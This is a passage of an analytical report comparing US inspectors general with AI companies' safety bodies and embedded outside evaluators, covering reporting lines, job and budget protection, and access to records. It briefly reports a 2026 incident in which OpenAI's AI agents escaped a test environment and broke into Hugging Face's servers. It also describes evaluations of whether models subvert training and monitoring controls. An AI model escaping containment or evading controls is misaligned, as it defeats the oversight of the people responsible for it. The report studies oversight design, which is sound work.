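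In October 2026 Hegseth announced a somewhat looser rule than he had promised. IGs would consider an anonymous complaint if it alleged fraud, waste or abuse, or if it contained specific, credible evidence of major wrongdoing, unlawful conduct or a substantial danger to the public. *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), from the small Ohio outlet J News Network, adds that he told the military departments to follow a policy set by the Defense Department's IG.

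Hegseth could change the work of military IGs by memo because they answer to commanders who answer to him. He had less formal control over the statutory IG, whose duties Congress had written into law. But if J News Network is right about where the 2026 policy came from, the statutory office had moved towards the secretary's position without any change in the law. By then the office had a new head, Platte Moring, whom the Senate had confirmed in December 2025 (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Platte B. Moring III*). *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes IGs across the government as caught between the priorities of the executive branch and their statutory independence. Having a second superior lets an IG report a finding elsewhere, but it does not make the IG willing to do so.

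### Reporting lines at AI companies

Company bodies can fit either model. Two of the most prominent, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, are in a position closer to that of Congress, so they fit neither. Each is a second superior to which a watchdog could report.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Whom it reports to or oversees | Closest government equivalent |
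|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, in its standard form | The board | Reports to the board and, for administration, to the chief executive | Statutory IG |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, after consulting the board | Advises company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Military IG |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Oversees the company's safety work for the board | A congressional committee |
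| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The company | Works with the chief executive and updates the board | None; partly a manager |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Elects some of the directors | Congress, at one remove |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | The company | Work within management | Military IG |

Internal audit comes closest to the statutory inspector general because it usually has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board or its audit committee, which approves the audit plan, hears the findings and decides on the head of audit's appointment and pay. The administrative line runs to the chief executive or another senior executive, who handles everyday matters such as expenses, office space and personnel rules.

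An internal auditor who reports findings to the board and answers to executives on administrative matters is in one way better placed than an inspector general, because the board that hears the findings also hires the auditor. Executives still have some influence through the administrative line, since they can delay an audit without forbidding it by being slow to approve new staff. The board must also be independent of the chief executive. If the chief executive effectively picks the directors, the auditor in practice answers to one superior.

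Frontier developers rely instead on bodies like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is closer to a commander's inspector general. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined how the group worked under OpenAI's safety framework at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the group, with a fast track to its chair for dangerous findings. The group decided whether to send a case on to the company's leaders and to the board, which could veto the leaders' decision.

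Caputo saw a weakness in the middle of this chain. The chief executive only had to consult the board before appointing the group's members, and the membership rotated every year. If the Preparedness Team thought a model was dangerous and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

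Being appointed by the agency head does not necessarily prevent a watchdog from being independent. Agency heads appoint many statutory IGs, and the law still protects those IGs' audits and their reporting to Congress. Caputo found no comparable guarantee for the Safety Advisory Group.

At OpenAI, the group's natural second superior is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the committee was created in May 2024. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the for-profit company. In practice the two boards were hard to separate, because Altman and most of the foundation's other directors sat on both.

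Both the committee and the advisory group were still in place in October 2026, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, appealed to them and to a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, described these bodies as responsible for overseeing safety at the company. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported him. Whoever is right about the dismissals, these conversations were a weak substitute for a reporting line. An IG can point to a law that requires the office to inform Congress, whereas an employee who talks informally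 to a director has to hope that management will not object later.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is harder to classify. Under the company's safety framework of October 2024, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and the company shared that decision with the board and the Trust. The officer also had to update the board on substantial breaches of the framework, which is a form of dual reporting. But the officer helped make the decisions that a watchdog would examine, and Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. The post is closer to that of a senior manager who has to keep the board informed.

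The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives Anthropic a layer above the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees would eventually elect a majority of the directors. The Trust does not test models or audit the company, so it depends on others for information. It could still help a watchdog, because some of the directors who hear the watchdog's findings would have been elected by people who gain nothing from a fast release.

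Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own senior staff. Its chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Schuett described that council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led a separate AGI Safety Council, which considers the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). Both councils are part of management, so they fit the military model. A second reporting line could run to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which Google DeepMind's executives do not control.

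The military model has advantages for an AI company. Engineers may speak more freely to colleagues than to an auditor who reports elsewhere, and an advisory group can give its view in days. But the model's weak point matters more in a company than in an army. A commander's IG spends much of its time on problems lower down, such as a badly run unit, which the commander usually wants to fix. At an AI company, the most important safety decision is often whether to release a model, and the chief executive or someone close to them makes it.

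### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Dual reporting is useful only if the second superior can act on what it hears. OpenAI's board seemed unusually able to do so. A nonprofit controlled the company, and four of the nonprofit's six directors were able to remove Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with them.

The four directors had no watchdog, and some of their information came through improvised channels. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. The memo drew heavily on screenshots from another executive. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

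Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

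Better evidence might have helped the board. It never published the details behind its accusation, so employees had to decide whether to believe it over a chief executive they knew, without being able to check it. Written findings from an independent auditor would have been harder to dismiss, though they might also have shown that the case was weaker than the directors believed. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

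Evidence alone would not have changed the balance of power. Congress controls an agency's budget, and the agency's staff cannot take its programmes to a competitor. OpenAI's staff could do nearly that, and Microsoft was ready to help them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom Caputo quotes, argued that a company would get rid of any internal safety body unless some power in its basic structure could counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo thought events had proved Tallarita right. By October 2024, OpenAI had lost almost half of the safety researchers who would have supplied a later board with its information.

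Caputo concludes that board-level oversight is not enough. He would have internal safety teams report directly to the board, which would also have to approve their members. The teams would have protection from dismissal and funding that did not depend on the company's growth. He admits that this would slow decisions and might still fail under enough pressure. The proposal would have given the 2023 board earlier and more reliable evidence, which is a good reason to adopt it, but would have done little about the employees' threat to leave.

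Anthropic's Trust is partly protected from that kind of pressure because its trustees can keep their positions without the approval of employees or the chief executive. But when Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

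## Protection from dismissal and defunding

A watchdog that reports to two superiors can still be dismissed or defunded by one of them. Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, reported to both the secretary and Congress but was removed in January 2025. Protection from dismissal limits who may remove a watchdog, on what grounds and by what procedure. Protection from defunding puts similar limits on cutting or withholding its money.

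### Four grades of protection

| Grade | What it takes to remove the watchdog | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at will | A decision, with no warning or reason | Most employees of US companies |
| Removal with notice and reasons | Advance warning to a second body, with an explanation | Statutory IGs |
| Removal for cause only | A good reason, which some laws define (as neglect of duty, for example) and others leave open | Governors of the Federal Reserve |
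| Fixed term ended only by the legislature | A decision of the legislature itself | The comptroller general, who heads GAO |

The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places the protection of statutory inspectors general (IGs) between removal at will and removal for cause. The president can dismiss an IG for any reason, but must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". An agency head who appoints an IG has the same power and the same duty to explain.

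The comptroller general is much harder to remove. The president cannot do it, and Congress can end the 15-year term early by impeachment, or by a joint resolution on grounds such as disability, inefficiency or malfeasance. But because Congress can remove the comptroller general, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the official may not exercise executive power. The comptroller general can therefore examine how an agency spends money but cannot run any part of the agency.

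It also matters who can dismiss the watchdog. An IG whose agency head can dismiss them, even with notice, depends on the person they audit. A company's head of internal audit whose contract lets the board dismiss them without a reason may still be safer from the chief executive than that IG is from the agency head.

### How the notice rule developed

When President Reagan took office in 1981, he removed all 15 IGs. He later renominated five of them, which calmed Congress. But L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, said the lasting damage came from the perception that IGs were political appointees who leave with each administration. IGs then kept their posts through every change of president until 2025, and this custom probably protected them better than the statute did.

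Presidents still removed individual IGs between elections. Congress added the 30-day notice requirement in 2008, but at least one federal court ruled that a president could satisfy it by saying he had lost confidence in the IG, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing also titled *Removal of Inspectors General*. Congress added the requirement for detailed reasons in 2022, after President Trump removed two IGs in the spring of 2020.

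The 2022 law also restricted two ways around the notice period. One was to put an IG on leave immediately and let the 30 days run out. The president can now do this only after a specific finding that the IG may threaten employees or the government's interests. The other was to install a friendly replacement. In May 2020 Trump had replaced the acting IG at the Department of Transportation with Howard Elliott, who also directed the department's pipeline safety agency and so became responsible for auditing his own work. Under the new rules the IG's first assistant takes over by default, and the president can substitute only someone who already works in an IG's office. The acting IG must also tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working on, which would help Congress notice if an investigation was dropped.

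President Biden was the first to remove an IG under the stricter rule. In March 2024 he told Congress that he would dismiss Martin Dickman, the Railroad Retirement Board's IG, and gave some information about a misconduct investigation involving Dickman. Senator Chuck Grassley thought the explanation was inadequate. Still, the case shows that a notice rule need not prevent the removal of an official accused of misconduct.

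### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, the White House personnel office sent inspectors general (IGs) a two-sentence email ending their appointments immediately "due to changing priorities". House Oversight Democrats counted 17 dismissed IGs across 18 agencies, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) says that 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed IGs then serving lost their posts. The agencies cut off the dismissed IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

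Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Trump to supply both immediately, but he had not replied by September.

Storch and seven other IGs sued in February. Judge Ana Reyes refused them emergency relief within days. On 24 September she wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," but declined to reinstate the eight, CBS News reported in *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. An injunction requires irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them 30 days later, and in her view losing 30 days' work was not irreparable harm. By the time of the ruling, Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

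Reyes left open whether the eight could claim back pay. She also did not decide whether the notice rule was constitutional, because the Supreme Court was about to hear a related case. She described the precedents that limit presidential removal as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. The lawsuit resumed after the Supreme Court ruled, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare to seek judgment without a trial.

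The notice rule was supposed to give Congress a month to object, but it failed because the president ignored it. The court's reasoning left little to deter him from doing so again, since the most an IG could expect from compliance was another month in office. The rule did give Reyes a clear standard for finding that the president had broken the law, but nobody with the power to reverse the dismissals did so.

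### What the Supreme Court's recent cases imply

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition".

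Neither case was about IGs. The FTC writes binding rules and takes companies to court, whereas an IG mostly examines the government itself, so the reasoning in *Slaughter* arguably does not apply to IGs. The Court also did not settle the position of officials appointed by agency heads, a group that includes many IGs. But the outlook for stronger protection is poor. House Democrats have proposed the Protect Our Watchdogs Act, which would allow IGs to be removed only for cause, and a president could now cite *Slaughter* against it.

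Even the existing notice rule is in doubt. Goldsmith (2025), writing days after the dismissals, thought the rule was probably unconstitutional. He considered the limits on choosing replacements lawful and more important. Soskin (2025), a former Transportation Department IG, took the government's side in the lawsuit. His *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* argued that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" for executive officials.

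An IG's staff may end up more secure than the IG. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers* that in October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps presidential power. If that ruling survives, a president could replace an IG quickly but would need better grounds to dismiss the office's auditors.

None of these constitutional limits apply to a private company. A board can promise its head of audit that they will be dismissed only for cause, and no court will object that this weakens the chief executive. But American courts rarely order a company to reinstate an executive dismissed in breach of contract, and usually award money instead. Much like the eight IGs, a dismissed auditor would have a good legal claim but no job. Unlike the IGs, the auditor would have a board that can overrule the chief executive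 the same day, if it is willing to.

### Withholding the money

A government can also disable a watchdog by withholding its funds. The IGs' joint council, CIGIE, gets most of its money from its members' offices. It trains their staff, investigates allegations against IGs, and runs Oversight.gov, where the public can find their reports. When the new fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, the White House budget office declined to release the council's funds. Oversight.gov went offline, as did the websites the council hosted for some IG offices. A spokesman for the budget office called IGs corrupt and partisan. The budget office released part of the money after Republican senators objected.

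Each IG still had a post and a budget, so the rules on removal did not apply. American law has a budget equivalent of the notice and reasons required for removal. The president's annual budget must show each IG's request beside the president's proposal, and an IG can add a comment if the proposed amount would seriously hamper the office. This helps Congress decide how much to provide, but it did not help CIGIE, whose problem was getting money that was already available to it.

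A company watchdog's protection depends on both its approved budget and who can freeze hiring, hold back a payment or reassign staff halfway through the year.

### Caputo's proposal

Caputo has the most complete proposal for protecting safety staff inside an AI company. He models it on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest on the government securities it holds, so it does not need yearly funding from Congress. He would apply similar protections to OpenAI's Preparedness Team and Safety Advisory Group.

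Because the chief executive chose the advisers the board relied on for warnings, Caputo would require the board to ratify or reject each appointment. He also objects that yearly rotation gave the group little time to gain experience.

Caputo would protect members of both bodies from removal, which OpenAI's framework did not do. He does not specify how strong this protection should be, though the agencies he cites had for-cause protection when he wrote in 2024. The company would also set aside money for both bodies that did not depend on its continued growth, so that members could oppose the chief executive without risking their livelihoods.

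The main objection, which Caputo raises himself, is that a chief executive who cannot dismiss an obstructive adviser has less "energy in the executive", a term that lawyers who favour a strong presidency use for the ability of one person in charge to act quickly. Friction also takes time and money that could go to developing useful products. Caputo answers that companies differ from government. A president is supposed to serve the public, so weakening the president harms the public. At an AI company, profit and the public good can conflict, and somebody needs to be secure enough to speak for the public.

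This answer is sound but incomplete, because the strength of the objection depends on what the protected person can do. An adviser who only writes reports cannot slow a release much, however secure the post. A safety officer who could block a release and could not be removed would seriously constrain the company, even when the officer was wrong. Strong job protection is therefore easiest to justify for people who only examine and report. The head of GAO, for example, has the most secure post in the table above but cannot give orders to agencies.

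The *Slaughter* decision ended for-cause protection at the FTC 20 months after Caputo wrote, so the agency no longer serves as one of his models. The decision does not undermine his argument about companies, because no constitutional rule requires one person to hold all the power in a company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The clearest test of job protection at an AI company came around the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had almost none. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. One of the dismissed employees, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and another, Mikita Balesni, also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the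 safety team. Forlini (2026) recounts the dismissals in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI gave its side in public statements and in an internal memo, which it shared with NPR. The researchers gave theirs in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. The table draws on that letter, Forlini's article and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

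| Point at issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Each broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | The company used pretexts to punish people who spoke out about safety or worked with outsiders |
| Korbak | No specific allegation in public | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
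| Wang | No specific allegation in public | OpenAI objected that she had accessed an executive's email. It had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | No specific allegation in public | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing company secrets |
| Procedure | A "thorough investigation" | Korbak received nothing in writing, and a guard took his badge and walked him out |
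| Effect on safety work | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and still wants outside evaluators | Colleagues are now afraid to speak, and OpenAI may use the dismissals to restrict evaluators |

OpenAI also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

These accounts do not establish who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons for keeping the details private, such as the interests of other employees, but outsiders cannot check its claim without them. The researchers' version is more specific and includes some facts that could count against them. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email meant for the executive, though she reported it within minutes. They also say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for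 the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. If so, he could have broken a rule with little warning that it existed, and whether the policies were "clear", as the company describes them, is central to the dispute.

The letter mentions another allegation, about a shared board-level memo. The three had heard it only as a rumour. They say that nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them and that it is based on a mistaken assumption.

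### Which protection would have changed the outcome

A rule requiring notice and reasons would have changed the procedure most, with little added burden. If OpenAI had copied the federal wording, with the board's Safety and Security Committee in place of Congress, the committee would have received a written explanation specific to each person a month before that person's dismissal. It could have asked which policy Korbak had broken and when the company adopted it, and asked METR what Korbak had told its staff. The researchers would have had a chance to answer the rumour about the memo. Instead, they wrote to the committee the week after they lost their jobs.

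The company could still have dismissed all three, but executives would have had to commit to reasons that a director could test. The committee's members sit on a board that can order the chief executive to stop, a power Congress did not have over the president in January 2025. If executives skipped the notice, as Trump did, the board could treat that alone as misconduct.

For-cause protection might not have saved the researchers' jobs either. Mishandling confidential information would be a valid cause under almost any contract, so the protection's value would have depended on who decided whether it had happened. It would have added little if the same executives decided, but OpenAI would have had to prove its case to a committee of independent directors or an outside arbitrator. A long fixed term is a poor fit for research staff because their projects change every few months. It makes more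 sense for a head of internal audit or the chair of an advisory group.

The stronger protections are more likely to shield real misconduct. Leaks are difficult to prove, and a company that had to prove one before acting might have to keep employing the person responsible. A fixed term could also protect someone who was merely bad at the job. Even a 30-day notice period would be dangerous if someone who was leaking secrets kept access to the company's models throughout.

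To handle this, a company could adapt the federal rules on putting an IG on leave. It could cut off an employee's access the same day if it gave the board a written finding of the threat and kept paying the employee while the board reviewed the case. Under these rules, OpenAI could still have taken Korbak's badge, but it would have had to explain why in writing.

A company also has to decide whom to protect. The notice rule for IGs covers the IG personally, while civil service law covers the staff. Caputo's proposal covers two named bodies at OpenAI, so it might not have protected safety staff outside them. A company could instead protect whoever performs particular duties, including acting as the contact for an outside evaluator. An evaluator depends on that person to find documents and explain how systems work. If the company can remove its contact without warning, the next contact has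 a reason to be less helpful. Whistleblower law protects certain disclosures but would not necessarily cover these everyday conversations.

### Shares and computing power

AI companies can put financial pressure on employees in a way that government departments can't. They pay many employees partly in shares that vest over several years, so someone dismissed halfway through usually loses the rest, which may be worth more than their salary. A safety researcher writing a critical report may bear this in mind even if no executive mentions it.

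Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents threatened to take even vested shares from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised when this became public, and OpenAI dropped the threat. Unvested shares remained an ordinary part of pay. A company could agree that a safety reviewer's shares would vest at once if it dismissed the reviewer without a cause that the board had approved. Without the exception for approved causes, the company might have to make a large payment to someone who had leaked its secrets.

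A safety team also needs computing power to run experiments, and an executive can weaken the team by giving that computing power to others. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

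Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew, because the promise was for 20% of what OpenAI had secured by a fixed date. If OpenAI's total had risen tenfold, the team's share would have fallen to 2%.

Caputo's separate fund would only partly solve this. A safety team could rent chips elsewhere, but the unreleased models it most needs to study are on the company's machines, and the company is unlikely to let them be moved. Part of the protected budget would therefore have to be an allocation of those machines, set as a percentage of the current total. The board would have to approve any cut before it took effect.

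## Guaranteed access to records, systems and staff

A watchdog with a secure post and a protected budget can still fail if the organisation chooses what the watchdog sees. Guaranteed access removes that choice. If access depends on permission, the organisation can withdraw it. The difference may not show for months, until the watchdog asks for something that would embarrass the organisation.

For full access, a watchdog needs records, including drafts, emails and data as well as finished reports. It needs to use live systems, or it will depend on extracts that somebody else has selected. It needs to interview staff without minders, since few employees will criticise a manager who is in the room. It also needs a way to overcome a refusal, such as a court order or an appeal to someone the organisation must obey.

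Access to live systems matters especially for AI models, because outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the controls around a model, and a tester who has only the model cannot check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

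### What an IG can demand

An IG cannot subpoena federal agencies, so in practice its right to see an agency's records depends on the agency head telling staff to comply. If the head refuses, the IG can report this to Congress, which can hold a hearing or cut the agency's budget.

Agency employees generally have to answer an IG's questions. They can refuse if their answers might lead to prosecution, but once investigators promise that prosecutors will not use those answers, the agency can fire employees who still refuse. Most IGs can subpoena documents, but not testimony, from people outside the government, so an official can avoid an interview by resigning. Congress made an exception for the Defense Department's IG, who can subpoena testimony too.

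### The Justice Department and "all records"

The law already entitled IGs to "all records" when the Justice Department began to withhold some. In 2010 lawyers at the FBI, part of the department, decided that other laws restricted the grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and consumer credit reports it could give the department's IG. The FBI had handed over such material for years, but it now began checking files before releasing them, which delayed several reviews.

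The Attorney General or the deputy eventually gave permission in those cases, saying the reviews would help them run the department. Michael Horowitz, who became the department's IG in 2012, objected that he should not need permission from the people he was examining.

In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose interpretations bind executive agencies, sided with the FBI on the main point. It reasoned that Congress had written detailed secrecy rules for these materials, and that general words like "all records" were not clear enough to override them. The IG could still have the material for reviews connected with law enforcement or with the Attorney General's supervision of the department, which covered most of the IG's important work, but not for some other reviews, such as routine financial audits.

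The opinion probably kept few documents from Horowitz, but it left the department to judge which of his reviews qualified. It also gave other agencies an argument they could apply to other secrecy laws. A year earlier, 47 IGs had complained to Congress about three bodies that had refused IGs access. One was the Peace Corps, which had withheld details of sexual assaults that its volunteers had reported.

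Congress settled the argument in December 2016, about six years after the FBI first raised it, by passing the Inspector General Empowerment Act. An IG's right of access now overrides any other law unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly refers to the IG and limits that access. The Defense Secretary can still withhold intelligence because such a provision grants that power.

A company could have the same problem. An audit charter may promise access to "all information", but company lawyers can later decide that legal privilege or a customer's contract prevents it. A safer charter would make the watchdog's access override every other company policy unless the board had approved a specific exception in advance. The charter could not override privacy law, so some disputes would remain.

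### GAO's lawsuit against the vice president

GAO first used its power to sue for records in February 2002. President George W. Bush had put Vice President Dick Cheney in charge of a task force on energy policy, and in April 2001 two Democratic members of the House asked GAO to find out whom the group had met. GAO asked who had attended the meetings, when they were held, what they were about and how much the task force had cost. Cheney's office gave GAO 77 pages, which GAO found of little use, and argued that GAO had no authority to demand the rest.

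The president or the White House budget director could have blocked the lawsuit by certifying that the records were of a protected kind and that releasing them would substantially impair the government's work. Neither did, and David Walker, then the comptroller general, sued.

In December 2002 Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered an injury, and Bates held that Walker had no personal stake. He also held that any injury to Congress was too vague because neither house nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit. Walker did not appeal. When GAO reported on the task force in August 2003, it could not determine how far outsiders had influenced the policy.

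A January 2017 law confirmed that the comptroller general may sue for records and required courts to respect that authority. This resolves one of Bates's objections, but whether it satisfies the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury is less certain.

An evaluator at an AI company might do better in court if its contract included a right of access, because breach of contract is an ordinary ground for a lawsuit. But 20 months passed between the original request to GAO and the ruling, and an AI company could release several major models in that time. A quick appeal to the board would be more useful than a lawsuit.

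### METR's access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). METR's team started the following month. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic calls their access "employee-like" and says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

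For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering).

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the new arrangement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. This was more than METR had expected. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

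These records affected what METR could conclude. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and accepted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of only the public report would have had much less basis for that view.

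All of this access depended on permission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because federal law empowers bank examiners to inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot remove them.

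METR used its revocable access to reach a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic's own. Gyges's conclusion that METR is not a meaningful check at all, based partly on its small staff and its ties to Anthropic, therefore seems too strong. But METR's findings so far are little evidence of what would happen if it asked for something Anthropic badly wanted to withhold.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

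On 12 September, Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower, with an agreed topic for each participant. The participants are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine versions of the model saved along the way, but the first phase concentrates on that one run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

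Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests of the models' alignment, documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

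Interviews are more restricted still. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

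Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. Limiting interviews to an approved list of employees removes much of that value, since the person who knows about a problem may not be on it. An employee who knows about a problem may also hesitate to come forward if the evaluator has to tell the company.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It is right that the field has no settled standard, as Anthropic has also said. But Altman chose employee access as his own benchmark in September, so the lack of an industry standard does not explain why the programme falls short of it. Caution in a first trial is a better explanation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not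 settled the details.

Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assignment. Apollo had agreed to send six people for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". The team was to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them in training, in tests and in use inside the company, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then said that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

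*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Meinke's account a mischaracterisation. Whichever account is right, OpenAI was interpreting the limits of an examination of itself, much as the Justice Department did in 2015, and any vagueness in an agreement helps the party that controls the files.

Transluce's terms include a partial remedy for disputes about access. Transluce can take them to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This resembles an IG's report to Congress about a refusal, except that the board can order the company to comply. Transluce will also publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

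### Access item by item

| Item | Statutory IG | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any programme of the agency | Safety practices, incidents, models and training, under Amodei's promise | One agreed topic for each organisation |
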